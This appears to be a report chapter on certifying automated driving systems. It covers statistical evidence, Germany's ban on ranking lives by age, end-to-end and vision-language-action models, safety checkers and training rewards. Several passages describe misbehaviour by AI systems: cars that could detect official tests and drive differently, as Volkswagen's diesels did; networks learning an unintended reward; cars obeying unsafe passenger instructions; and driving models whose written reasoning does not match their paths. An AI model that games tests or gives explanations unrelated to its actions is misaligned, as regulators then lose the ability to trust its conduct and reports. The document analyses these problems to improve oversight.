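A manufacturer that knows the test can also prepare for it. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test. The cars used their full pollution controls in the laboratory and much weaker ones on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Engineers at West Virginia University had helped expose the fraud by measuring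 exhaust gases on ordinary roads.

An ADS can recognise a test far better than those diesels could. It tracks its exact location, so it can detect when it is on a proving ground, and it can use its cameras to tell a foam dummy on a rail from a person. A dishonest developer could program the car to leave cyclists 2 metres of space on the proving ground and 1 metre everywhere else.

Honest developers can produce a milder version of the same problem. If engineers know that the approval test uses a dummy crossing at 5 km/h, they will tune the car until it handles that dummy perfectly. The test result then overstates how well the car deals with other pedestrians, such as a man on crutches. A learned planner could even pick up the difference between test tracks and streets from its training data without anybody intending it. The EU regulation reduces this risk by letting the authority vary the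 tests, though the manufacturer still knows roughly what to expect.

### Learning more from fewer miles

Developers usually make up for a shortage of test miles with simulation. They can replay one dangerous moment thousands of times, varying the light, the speed and the person in the road, instead of waiting years for it to recur. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of the human drivers. The software avoided all the simulated crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulation is also the only practical way to study forced choices between lives. But an authority can't learn from simulation how often each situation occurs, and the results depend on the details of the simulated scenes. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) examines the effect of simplifying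 those details by running the UN driver models on recorded traffic and again on simplified versions of the same scenes.

Near misses offer more data from the road. The American study behind the test of driver models recorded 682 near-crashes of the relevant kind for every 3 crashes, so counting them gives more than 200 times as many events. RoSPA wants mandatory reporting of near misses, distress and harassment, and wants the authorities to track whether people walk or cycle less because the cars frighten them. However, a count of near misses is useful only if they are defined well. The American researchers found most of theirs by looking for sudden manoeuvres such as hard braking, so a car that passed very close to cyclists without braking would have scored well.

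Everyday conduct is easier to measure than crashes or near misses because it happens on every trip. The rule of 3/n applies to overtaking as well as to deaths. To show with 95% confidence that a car leaves a cyclist too little room in fewer than one pass in 1,000, an assessor needs 3,000 passes without a failure. That might take a month, whereas the equivalent claim about deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles. The passes would have to cover many streets, types of bicycle and weather conditions, since 3,000 passes on one straight road are evidence only about that road.

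An authority can take these measurements without warning. Its staff could order a robotaxi as ordinary passengers, or cycle around the city with a distance sensor and a trailer. The car could not easily detect the test, so unannounced tests guard well against fraud and overpreparation. They also show how the current software drives. They can't safely cover emergencies, because testers would have to put themselves in danger, for example by stepping in front of a moving car.

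An authority can also allow a small fleet first and a larger one if the evidence is good. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies and rules that change as knowledge grows. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that their calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. It proposes asking how much the mileage adds to the confidence that earlier tests and design work already justify. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes related work by Bishop and colleagues on limiting the risk while a fleet grows, since early claims of safety may be wrong.

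The size of each stage affects both the possible harm and the strength of the evidence. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have about one crash that injures a pedestrian every 2.9 million miles. If a new vehicle were three times as dangerous, a first stage of a million miles would cause about one such crash. But a first stage with no such crashes would rule out only rates above nearly nine times the human one. If the authority then allowed ten million miles on that evidence alone, and the true rate were just under that limit, about 30 crashes would follow unless somebody intervened. Before it expands the fleet, the authority therefore needs the overtaking measurements and the near misses as well as the crash count, and a rule for when to stop.

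## Whether it matters why the vehicle acted as it did

Overtaking gaps, near misses and crash counts describe what a car did, but a few ethical requirements concern why it did it. An authority could watch a fleet for decades without learning whether the cars comply with these requirements. The clearest example is the ban, written into Germany's Road Traffic Act, on ranking people by age or sex when somebody is bound to be hurt.

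### The ban in German and EU law

Section 1e of the Act, in force since July 2021, requires an autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider their importance and put human life first. If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weight those lives further by personal characteristics. The government's explanatory notes, in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), give age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples. The government bases the rule on the ethics commission's work and on the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the right to life. It chose a general rule because it thought any attempt to settle individual dilemmas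 in advance would leave gaps.

The European Commission's 2022 regulation imposes the same ban in almost identical words. The next sentence of its Annex II adds that the vehicle must not put the lives of people inside it ahead of those of people outside.

Neither ban forbids choosing by the number of people at risk, since being one of five people is not a personal characteristic. Going by the wording alone, a car may still steer towards one person to spare five.

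The phrase "provide for" is harder to interpret. On a narrow reading, a system provides for a weighting only if somebody designed one into it. A learned planner that brakes slightly less hard for older people because of an unintended pattern in its training data would then comply. On a broad reading, the system breaks the rule whenever a person's age changes what it does in a forced choice, even if nobody intended it. The broad reading protects people better, but the manufacturer's design documents can't show compliance with it, because they describe only what the engineers intended.

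### What the German authority asks for

Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) decides whether to approve a vehicle. Under the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Verordnung zur Genehmigung und zum Betrieb von Kraftfahrzeugen mit autonomer Fahrfunktion* (2022), the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets the functional requirements and submits an operating manual, a functional description, safety and IT security concepts, and a catalogue of test scenarios. It must also show that the vehicle can handle environmental conditions that tests can't reproduce. The KBA's web page, *National type approval for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*, refers applicants to this list and adds an assessment of the manufacturer. Neither the ordinance nor the page requires a specific document about personal characteristics.

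Certification may therefore depend heavily on the manufacturer's word. The Act requires a binding declaration that the vehicle meets section 1e, and the notes in the Bundestag bill allow the authorities to rely on that declaration for a transitional period where they can't yet check a technical requirement. The notes don't list the ban among these requirements, but it is an obvious candidate.

The KBA could go further. Under the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr ordinance, it can demand more information during the application, and access to the software and algorithms once a vehicle is on the market. Every relevant requirement in the ordinance must also be tested, at least in simulation. This arguably includes the ban, because the ordinance requires manufacturers to follow section 1e when the car weighs risks and picks a manoeuvre. But the pass criteria cover matters such as crossing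 pedestrians, vehicles cutting in, lane changes and turning, and none of them sets out how to decide whether a car ignored somebody's age.

### One swerve, several reasons

Forced choices are too rare for crash records to show compliance. Suppose, unrealistically, that all seven of Waymo's crashes that injured pedestrians had been forced choices between an older and a younger adult, and that the car had hit the older one five times. A car that chose at random would hit the older person at least five times out of seven in 23% of cases, so the record would not prove that the car favoured younger people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a car that hits the older person 70% of the time, an investigator would need roughly 50 such crashes. At Waymo's rate, that would take almost two billion miles, even if every crash that injured a pedestrian were a forced choice of this kind.

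Even with a larger sample, the same outcome could still have several causes. A car whose brakes have failed might be able to go left, towards a woman of 75, or right, towards a woman of 30. If it goes left, an investigator might consider these explanations.

| Why the car went left | Does it break the ban? |
|---|---|
| There was more room to lose speed on the left | No |
| The planner goes left whenever two paths score the same | No |
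| The detector found the older woman too late, because few training images showed people with walking frames | Probably not, though it is unfair to her |
| The planner gives a lower value to older people's lives | Yes |

The car's path and the victim's injuries are the same in all four rows. A car that went right might also have broken the ban, if its planner gave the older woman a lower value but the extra room on the right outweighed that difference.

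German law requires the car to store data including its position, speed, acceleration, the state of its lights and its software version, but not what it detected or how it classified the people in front of it. The stored data alone therefore wouldn't show why it acted as it did.

### Showing that a characteristic makes no difference

The most direct evidence that a vehicle did not act on a person's age or sex would be a design in which that information never reaches the planner. An assessor can confirm that perception passes no label for age or sex to the planner, although people's size and movement are still clues to their age. An end-to-end model receives the camera images directly, so it may have no connection between perception and planner to examine.

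A developer can also make the characteristic irrelevant by limiting the car's choices. A car that always brakes in its lane and never swerves towards anybody doesn't choose between the person ahead and a person on the pavement. The German ordinance tends towards this approach. Its general rule on collisions relies on emergency braking and on swerves that endanger nobody else, and its criterion for vehicles that cut in gives braking priority over a swerve that would no longer succeed. An assessor can check such a policy much more easily than they can check that a car gives no weight to age. However, the car will sometimes hit three people ahead of it when it could have hit one beside them. The policy also doesn't cover every case, since a car with failed brakes may have to steer towards somebody.

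Where the car does choose, a tester can use the simulated swaps described earlier. The tester puts an older woman on the left and a younger one on the right, records where the car goes, then swaps them and runs the scene again with the same random numbers. If the car goes left both times, the women's ages made no difference in that scene, but if it hits the older woman both times, age probably affected the choice.

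This test can compare many kinds of people. Five age bands, two sexes and three levels of mobility give 30 kinds of person and 435 pairs. With 1,000 scenes for each pair, the tester makes 435,000 comparisons, which is feasible in simulation and far more than the ordinance's minimum of three sets of parameters for each dangerous scenario. If the tester drew the scenes at random and found no difference in any of them, then by the 3/n rule a difference should occur in fewer than about 7 in a million scenes of that kind. But the tester would learn nothing about the effect of religious dress, for example, if every simulated person wore jeans.

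The hardest part is changing one thing at a time. A tester who changes only the age label given to the planner tests the planner cleanly, but learns nothing about age information that arrives by another route. Redrawing the person in the simulated camera image tests the whole system, but a child is also smaller than an adult, moves differently and may be harder to detect. If the car then takes another path, the tester can't easily tell whether it gave weight to the person's age or detected the person late. Comparing two adults of the same height and build is fairer, but doesn't help with children. The ordinance also requires developers to check their simulators against real trials, but nobody can run a real trial in which a car must hit one of two people.

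If the planner is a learned network, an investigator can also look inside it, usually with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict a property from the network's internal values. The investigator shows the network thousands of pedestrians, records those values, and checks whether the probe can tell children from adults. It almost certainly can, because any network that estimates height has most of the information needed to guess who is a child.

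The presence of information therefore doesn't show that the network uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, a study of a language model, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) found that how easily a probe could read a grammatical property was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it. They tested reliance by erasing the property from the model's internal numbers and checking whether its answers changed. An investigator could do the same with age in a simulated forced choice. If the car still goes left after the erasure, it probably wasn't relying on age in that scene. But the method erases only the traces of age it can find, and others may survive in a different form. The erasure may also damage the network's estimate of size, and the car could then change course for a reason unrelated to age.

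For a car with a separate planner, swapping people in simulation and checking the planner's inputs together give fairly strong evidence that the car doesn't treat people differently, because each method covers some of what the other misses. For an end-to-end model, most of the evidence has to come from the swaps. Looking inside the network is currently more useful for explaining a difference found in simulation than for certifying that none exists.

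### Slowing down for a child

German traffic law prevents developers from taking the simplest approach, which would be to delete age from the system. Section 3(2a) of the road traffic regulations, the StVO, requires drivers to rule out any danger to children, older people and people in need of help, in particular by reducing speed and being ready to brake. The same numbered item of Section 1e that contains the ban on weighting also requires an autonomous vehicle to follow the traffic rules addressed to drivers. The car therefore has to treat a seven-year-old on the kerb differently from an adult, but disregard their ages if it can no longer avoid hitting one of them.

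Britain's draft principle on people most at risk calls for similar consideration. The European Commission's regulation lists wheelchair users among the road users that the automated driving system may have to detect. Using a wheelchair is a strong clue to physical constitution, which the German government gives as an example of a personal characteristic. The German ordinance requires the car to predict how the people around it will behave, and a prediction that ignored age would be worse, since a child is more likely than an adult to run after a ball. A car without information about such characteristics would be impartial if it were forced to choose whom to harm, but it would also be more likely to face that choice.

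The EU text contains a further tension. One sentence after the rule on people outside the vehicle, it advises that the strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should take account of how vulnerable the road users are. Suppose that a collision at a certain speed kills 2% of 30-year-olds and 8% of 75-year-olds (invented figures). A car that minimised expected deaths would steer towards the younger person because of their age. The best way to reconcile the two sentences is probably to interpret vulnerability as depending on how someone is travelling, so that the car may favour a pedestrian over people behind airbags but not an older pedestrian over a younger one, though the regulation doesn't specify this.

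A developer could try to satisfy both duties with a switch. In ordinary driving, the planner would receive the label "child" and use it to slow down and leave more room. When every available path carried a high risk of killing somebody, the software would withhold the label. An engineer could use model checking to prove that the switch works as specified, and a tester could run the swaps in both conditions. Replacing an adult on the kerb with a child in ordinary driving should make the car slow down, while swapping the two in a forced choice should change nothing. A car that treated everybody alike in both conditions would fail the first test.

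The switch needs a threshold, however, and Bonnefon and colleagues have warned that it is hard to say where ordinary risk management becomes a dilemma. Suppose a boy is on the left pavement and a man of 40 is on the right. The car moves half a metre to the right to give the boy more room, as a considerate driver might. A second later, both step into the road. Because it moved, the car can now miss the boy but not the man. The boy's age therefore helps determine who is hit, even though the planner never compares the two lives during the emergency.

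This seems acceptable, because the move to the right added very little to the man's risk and was meant to prevent any collision. It would have been much less acceptable if the car had driven close to the man to stay far from the boy. So the ban isn't enough on its own. An authority also needs to limit how much risk a car may shift from one person to another while nobody is yet in danger, and it can check compliance by measuring the car's position.

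### The moral Turing test

Philosophers and computer scientists have debated a general version of this problem for more than two decades. In *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered adapting Alan Turing's test, in which a machine passes if a questioner can't tell it from a human in conversation, by restricting the conversation to right and wrong. They saw that this moral test rewards a machine for giving good reasons, which suits a follower of Kant better than a utilitarian, who cares about what the machine does.

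Allen and his colleagues therefore described a comparative version of the test. A judge reads accounts of what a human and a machine did, with any clues to their identity removed, and says which behaved less morally. The machine passes if the judge doesn't pick it more often than the human. For cars, the judge might read how two drivers treated the same cyclist, without knowing which was the robotaxi. They acknowledged that the standard might be too low, since people may reasonably want a machine to behave better than they do.

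Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz (2016) rejected the whole approach in *Against the moral Turing test*. They argued that a test based on imitation is open to deception, can pass a system whose reasoning is inadequate, and can accept a system that behaves less ethically than it could. All three problems could arise in driving. A car might detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour, as Volkswagen's diesels did. It might stop at pedestrian crossings because it has learned to stop for white stripes with something upright on them, and so fail to stop where the paint has worn away. Or it might be only as careful as a human driver around parked vans, even though it can react faster and look in every direction at once. Arnold and Scheutz wanted designers to use verification instead, by building transparent, accountable reasoning that reliably indicates how the system will act. This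 is close to what Fisher proposed at York.

As the example of the crossing shows, knowing why a vehicle acted as it did helps predict how it will act in places nobody tested. Defenders of judging conduct can fairly answer that a tester should include some crossings with worn paint. But the tester has to think of doing so, and is more likely to think of it after finding out what the network responds to.

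Defenders can also point out that, under the law on careless driving, courts judge drivers mostly by what they do. Even discrimination law, which is explicitly about the grounds for treating people differently, often works this way. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of pensionable age swim free, which at the time meant women from 60 and men from 65. Mr James, aged 61, had to pay, while his wife, also 61, got in free. The council had meant to help pensioners and had no hostility towards men. The House of Lords still found sex discrimination, because Mr James would have got in free if he had been a woman. A tester can apply the same test to a car by swapping two people in a simulation and checking whether the car acts differently, without knowing what anybody intended.

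Intention still matters in criminal law, where it can distinguish murder from an accident even if the car moves identically in both cases. But the law considers a driver's intention largely to decide how much to blame the driver, and blaming a planner would achieve nothing. Charisi and colleagues observe that an artificial agent's motivation to behave ethically comes from its designers, its users and society's regulators. If a car did weight people by age, it would be more useful to examine the motives of the engineers who added the weighting or failed to notice it, and their records would be better evidence than the car.

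Public judgement is a less reliable guide than the law. In the Moral Machine experiment, published by Edmond Awad and colleagues in 2018, people around the world made about 40 million choices about whom a driverless car should spare, and one of their strongest preferences was for sparing the young. If judges with that preference ran the comparative test on forced choices, they could give the better mark to a car that broke German law by favouring the young. An authority that must enforce a ban on choosing by age can't leave the decision to people who would approve of such choices.

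Suppose a planner assigns a lower value to people over 70, but no car in the fleet ever meets a situation in which that value matters. Nobody could find this breach by judging the cars' conduct on the road. Someone who cares only about outcomes will struggle to say what is wrong with the planner, apart from the risk that the value may matter one day. The German government's appeal to human dignity suggests that a manufacturer shouldn't build a ranking of human lives into a product at all. An inspector could find the value in a planner that engineers wrote by hand and have it removed quickly, but a learned planner may have no single number to remove.

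## Whether there are still separate parts to certify

Some newer driving systems have no separate planner or pedestrian detector for an assessor to examine. Fisher's proposal, the bias tests on detectors and the guarantees built up part by part all depend on the assessor being able to find the relevant part.

### One network from camera to path

An end-to-end model is a single trained network that turns sensor data into a driving path, or directly into steering and braking. Engineers often start by training it on recordings of human driving. The network receives the camera images from one recorded moment and produces a path. A training program compares this path with the one the human took, then adjusts the network's internal numbers, of which there may be billions, to bring the two closer together. It repeats this for millions of other moments.

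In a modular system, engineers train a detector to find people and then build a planner that uses its results. In an end-to-end model, each correction runs back through the whole network, "all the way from controls to sensor inputs", according to Tesla's AI chief Ashok Elluswamy, quoted in Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. Elluswamy also said that the network can learn "subtle value judgments", such as whether to drive around a puddle. This is an advantage where nobody can write the rule down, as may be true of "be considerate". But it also means that the car may trade its passengers' comfort against a cyclist's safety in a way that nobody at the company chose.

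Suppose a modular car hits the woman who stepped out from between the vans. An investigator can check the car's list of detected objects. If she was on it well before the car braked, the detector worked and the fault is probably in the planner. In an end-to-end car, the investigator has only the images, the path and the unlabelled numbers between them. An assessor has the same difficulty before approval. The argument that a car stops for everybody in its lane depends on a point where the detector's guarantee ends and the planner's begins. A rule-based agent like Fisher's also needs a list of options to choose from.

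Updates to end-to-end models are also harder to assess. An engineer who widens the overtaking gap in a modular planner can show that the detector is unchanged, so the old detector tests still count. Retraining an end-to-end model to leave bicycle trailers more room might also change how it behaves around prams, and the only way to find out is to repeat the pram tests.

### Which companies have kept the parts

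Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies developing end-to-end systems. Wayve is based in London, so British officials will probably have to judge one early. In China, Li Auto and XPeng announced models in 2025 that combine driving with language. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, argued in 2024 for the opposite approach, in which several networks and hand-written code do separate jobs.

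*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a mixed design, in which a large model is trained end to end but still produces explicit objects, their attributes and a map of the road. Other software uses these to check the car's decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems fall short of the company's safety standard for a service as large as its own. Waymo has tried such systems and has more driverless experience than its rivals, so its view deserves weight, but it also gains if regulators come to distrust a cheaper design.

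The mixed design helps an assessor less than it first seems to, because the parts of Waymo's model also pass each other embeddings, long lists of numbers whose meaning the network learned in training. The embeddings may carry information about age even if the object list has no label for it. So although the model has an interface between perception and decision-making, engineers did not specify all the information that passes through it.

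### How the Dutch authority approved Tesla's system

Tesla's FSD Supervised is the nearest thing Europe has to a precedent for approving an end-to-end system. It doesn't make the car autonomous, because the driver remains responsible and must be ready to take over at once, according to the *explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands* from RDW, the Dutch approval authority. But RDW still had to decide what to examine in a system of this kind.

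In *ADAS L2 developments*, a set of RDW slides, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) explain why end-to-end driver assistance may not meet all the existing UN rules. The rules set specific limits, and engineers sometimes can't practically hold a large learned model to them. The traditional tests also rely on the same manoeuvre giving the same result each time, which may not happen with such a model. The slides don't name Tesla, but they describe an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law. RDW cited that article as the basis for Tesla's approval, according to heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*.

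Under Article 39, the manufacturer has to explain why its technology is incompatible with a rule and prove by tests that it is at least as safe and as good for the environment as the rule requires. That comparison doesn't include fairness between road users. If an authority waived a rule that protected cyclists in particular, the manufacturer could meet the safety condition with evidence about overall safety.

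RDW judged FSD Supervised mostly by its behaviour. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 1,000 test runs by the agency and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe with data from recent Teslas without the system, and its experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. The process that Gouweleeuw and Mostert set out adds an audit of the whole organisation, a check of the simulation tools and a "Driving Behaviour Exam". RDW does not mention any inspection of the network's internals, though it withholds commercially sensitive details.

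Since approving the system, RDW has had Tesla report every month instead of every year. By June 2026, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with it in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That record reflects the network and its human supervisors together, and RDW says the system is at least as safe as other driver assistance because it strictly monitors the driver. An authority judging the same network in a driverless car could not rely on that reason or on much of the record.

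### Cars that take instructions

A vision-language-action (VLA) model adds language to an end-to-end system. Engineers start with a model that has gained some general knowledge of the world from pictures and text, then train it to drive. It receives camera images, the car's recent motion and sometimes an instruction. It typically writes a sentence or more about the scene, such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk", and then produces a path.

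*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of linking the sentence to the path. AutoVLA writes its path in the same way as its text, one piece at a time, choosing each movement from a fixed vocabulary. Nvidia's Alpamayo models write one sentence, and a second network then generates the path. ORION passes its planner a numerical summary instead of the words.

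Passengers can ask a car that takes instructions to do something reckless, a danger that older designs didn't have. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which a car reverses on request without checking what is behind it, or obeys an unsafe instruction as it approaches a yellow light. The paper's method for building a safety case for such cars, RAISE, starts from the car industry's usual hazard analysis. The analyst lists what the system must do, how each function could fail, and the situations in which a failure would matter. They then rate how severe, likely and controllable each resulting hazard is, and set a safety goal for the worst ones.

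Yu and colleagues applied RAISE to SimLingo, a research model that drives in the CARLA simulator using only a camera. They listed five functions, including processing camera information properly, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing and being at an intersection. For example, a passenger stuck behind a cyclist might say "go round him" while a lorry is approaching. The function is rejecting dangerous instructions, the situation is overtaking, and the failure is that the car obeys. The safety goal would be for the car to refuse to overtake unless the oncoming lane is clear.

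A car that refused every instruction would meet that goal but would never take its passenger anywhere. Yu and colleagues therefore extend the analysis to "safe events", in which the car ought to do what the passenger asks, such as overtaking once the lorry has gone. They produce two reusable templates, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts adequate ones. The analyst fills in the details for a particular system, then keeps dividing the claims until the system's documentation contains evidence for each.

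SimLingo's five functions are not separate components, because the same model interprets the image, handles the instruction and chooses the path. An assessor therefore can't test the rejection of instructions in isolation, as they could test a detector. The argument is divided by what the car should do and where, and it rests on the system's documents and outputs. This is a sensible way to organise output-based evidence, since it shows which situations nobody has tested. But it doesn't give the assessor a reason to expect good behaviour in those situations, whereas knowledge of a part can.

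The SimLingo case is also narrow, because its claim that the system is sufficiently safe covers only a simulator where pedestrians and vehicles move at random. Real pedestrians react to the car, for example by waving it on or hesitating because it hesitated. RAISE starts with a search for hazards, as Leveson would want, but ends with finding documents that support each claim, which invites the confirmation bias she warned about.

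The main ethical difficulty is dividing instructions into safe and dangerous. "Squeeze past him" might lead to a collision once in 10,000 passes and frighten the cyclist every time. The passenger saves time by putting at risk a cyclist who has no part in the conversation. Passengers can also phrase the same request in endless ways, and a car that rejects "overtake now" may accept "I'm late for my daughter's operation". Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous wording, hostile wording and ethical decision-making to future work.

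### A checker that can veto a path

One response is to let the learned model propose paths and add a simpler program, a checker, that rejects the unsafe ones. An assessor could then verify the checker thoroughly and treat the rest as a black box. The best-known set of rules for such a checker is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye proposed in 2017. It gives mathematical form to a few principles of careful driving, such as not hitting the car in front and being cautious where visibility is limited.

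The rule for following another car gives a minimum gap:

minimum gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the car in front. In the worst case the formula covers, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at B, and the rear car accelerates at a for its whole response time, ρ, before braking at b, its guaranteed minimum braking. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

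Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), the response time is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. The minimum gap is then 6.9 + 0.25 + 27.7 − 12.1, or about 23 metres. If the developer promises harder braking and sets b to 6, the gap falls to about 14 metres. The formula and the proof that the rear car can stop in time stay the same, but whoever sets b decides how cautious the car is, because a higher b makes the car rely more on its brakes and leaves less room for a wet road.

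A checker can't see between the parked vans, so somebody has to choose how close to the car a person might step out. With the brakes and response time used earlier, a distance of 10 metres would limit the car to about 32 km/h, and 5 metres would limit it to about 20 km/h. An authority could write that distance into a regulation and inspect it in every car. That would be a fair demand on any developer, because it applies whatever kind of network proposes the paths.

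A checker can veto a path only if the hazard appears in its data, so if it takes its list of objects from the same network that missed the bicycle trailer, it will approve the same bad pass. A developer can give the checker its own sensors and detector, but then the assessor must examine a second detector, with all the problems of the first. The checker also needs a safe fallback for when it rejects every proposed path.

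Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a checker that the company already uses, an independent onboard layer that compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic law and blocks any that fails. But this layer is itself "AI-based", so it is probably not the small program that a model checker could search exhaustively. In Waymo's account from 2025, the part of the model that generates the paths also generates signals for validating them, which suggests that the paths and the signals may share some mistakes.

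Even a perfect checker sets only a minimum standard for each path. It could enforce a 1.5-metre gap, because that rule applies to one path at one moment, but it couldn't detect whether the paths it permits, taken together, shift risk from car occupants to cyclists. It also couldn't detect whether the network chose between two permitted paths because of somebody's age.

### Certifying the data and the reward

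An assessor could instead examine the data used to train the network. At York, Hodsdon made an exception for training data, and the case for examining it is stronger for an end-to-end model, which learns from the data how to behave as well as how to perceive its surroundings. If the human drivers in the recordings typically pass cyclists at 1 metre, a network that imitates them will tend to do the same. An assessor can measure those gaps before training starts and count how many of the recorded passes involve a trailer or a cargo bike.

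The quantity of data limits this kind of inspection. Teslarati reported that Tesla's fleet supplies the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, and that software picks the most useful samples. Nobody can watch all that, so the assessor would have to rely on random samples and on labels that another network produced. The assessor should also examine the software that picks the samples, because it could discard most of the slow, uneventful passes that show considerate driving.

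Many developers also train the network with rewards. In simulation, it tries different actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually comes to favour the actions that score well. The weights in the planner's cost function can reappear as weights in the reward, where an assessor could read them and object that delay counts for too much. The ethical decision can then be found in one place again, in the developer's training setup instead of in the car.

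A network doesn't necessarily learn what its designers meant to reward. Suppose the reward penalises any pass within 1.5 metres of a cyclist, and every simulated cyclist rides an ordinary bicycle in a straight line. The network may learn to leave 1.5 metres from the handlebars, which is too little for a trailer or for somebody wobbling uphill. The written reward would still look exemplary. Certifying the reward is therefore much like certifying the developer's process, since both show what the company was aiming for.

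Waymo uses a program called the Critic to review its fleet's driving and flag poor behaviour, and engineers use improved versions of those events to train the next Driver. Waymo's driverless cars now supply far more data than its human drivers do, so if the Critic doesn't flag a tight pass of a cyclist, the habit can persist from one version to the next. Waymo warns that without a discerning Critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework". Yet Waymo says that the Driver, the Critic and the simulator all derive from the same underlying model, so they could miss the same problems. An authority could reasonably ask to test the Critic by running it on recordings of good and bad passes that cyclists had already graded.

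### The car's own explanation

A vision-language-action (VLA) model seems more useful to an assessor than any of this, because it produces written reasons for its actions. The European Commission's expert group would consider letting a vehicle break a traffic rule if the vehicle can explain why. A car that wrote "crossing the solid line to give the cyclist room" would appear to meet that condition, as long as that was its actual reason for crossing.

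There may no longer be separate parts to certify. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that reason, points out that some models produce their reasoning text and the vehicle's path from the same visual features, without the path depending on the text.

The practical reason, according to the survey, is that writing out an argument takes too long for a moving car. Even when the path is meant to depend on the text, a model can learn to go straight from image to path without using what it wrote, because this is easier to learn, according to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*.

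Manalu and colleagues tested this on four models. They let each model write its reasoning for a scene, changed the text, and had the model produce a new path from the same images. Some changes reversed the meaning, such as replacing "nudge left" with "nudge right". Others deleted the text or replaced it with rows of dots. Because any rewording can change a model's output slightly, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

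With AutoVLA and ORION, removing the text or replacing it with dots moved the path nearly five times as far as changing its meaning did. Their paths depended on some text being present, but little on its content. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to meaning. The most effective change moved its path by an average of 0.64 metres, which is only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras but enough to matter a good deal to a cyclist.

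A car that responds only weakly to a sentence has an advantage when the sentence is wrong. If the sentence says the road is clear but the cameras show a child, the car should go by the cameras. But this independence also makes the sentence a poor guide to what the car will do.

Manalu and colleagues also compared the direction each model said it would take with the side on which its path ended, without changing anything.

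| Model | Scenes | Path matched the stated direction |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, first dataset | 202 | 187 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, second dataset | 74 | 66 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 121 | 59 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 155 | 71 (46%) |

The Alpamayo models' paths agreed with their words about as often as chance would predict. The measure may somewhat understate their agreement, because a car can nudge left around a truck on a road that bends right and still finish on the right. AutoVLA's path usually agreed with its words, but changing the words hardly moved the path. The two probably agree because both come from the same images, not because the words determine what the car does.

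In a third test, they edited the images to remove the object a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck. The new explanations consistently left out the object, which is encouraging, but the planned paths didn't always change to match. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed about the same.

These results cover only four models, and a robotaxi company might build one whose explanations are more closely tied to its actions. An authority could require developers to run the same tests before anyone relies on a car's explanations in court. Another approach is to explain the network from outside. Motional, a driverless-car company, has worked with MIT researchers on a Concept-Wrapper Network meant to make black-box driving models easier to interpret. Any such tool would have to pass the same kind of test, which checks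 whether the car's path changes when the concept does.

### Software that stays fixed between updates

All of these checks depend on the network on the road being the one the assessor examined. The UN regulations of June 2026 help here. A law firm's summary, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), lists a "prohibition on self-modifying AI", but its explanation is milder, saying that the framework "assumes" the software won't learn in the vehicle in ways that change its driving in real time.

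Without a rule that keeps the software fixed, each car's software could come to differ from the tested version. A robotaxi that worked mostly outside nightclubs might learn to edge through crowds, while one in a quiet suburb might not, so testing one would provide little evidence about the other. If the software is fixed, an authority can pool the evidence from every car running the same version, and an investigator can replay a crash on the network that was driving at the time.

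The rule doesn't stop a company from retraining the network at its offices and distributing the updated version, which is how these systems usually improve. Retraining an end-to-end model may change every behaviour the authority tested. Gouweleeuw and Mostert therefore list the effect of software updates among the things to assess after an exemption.

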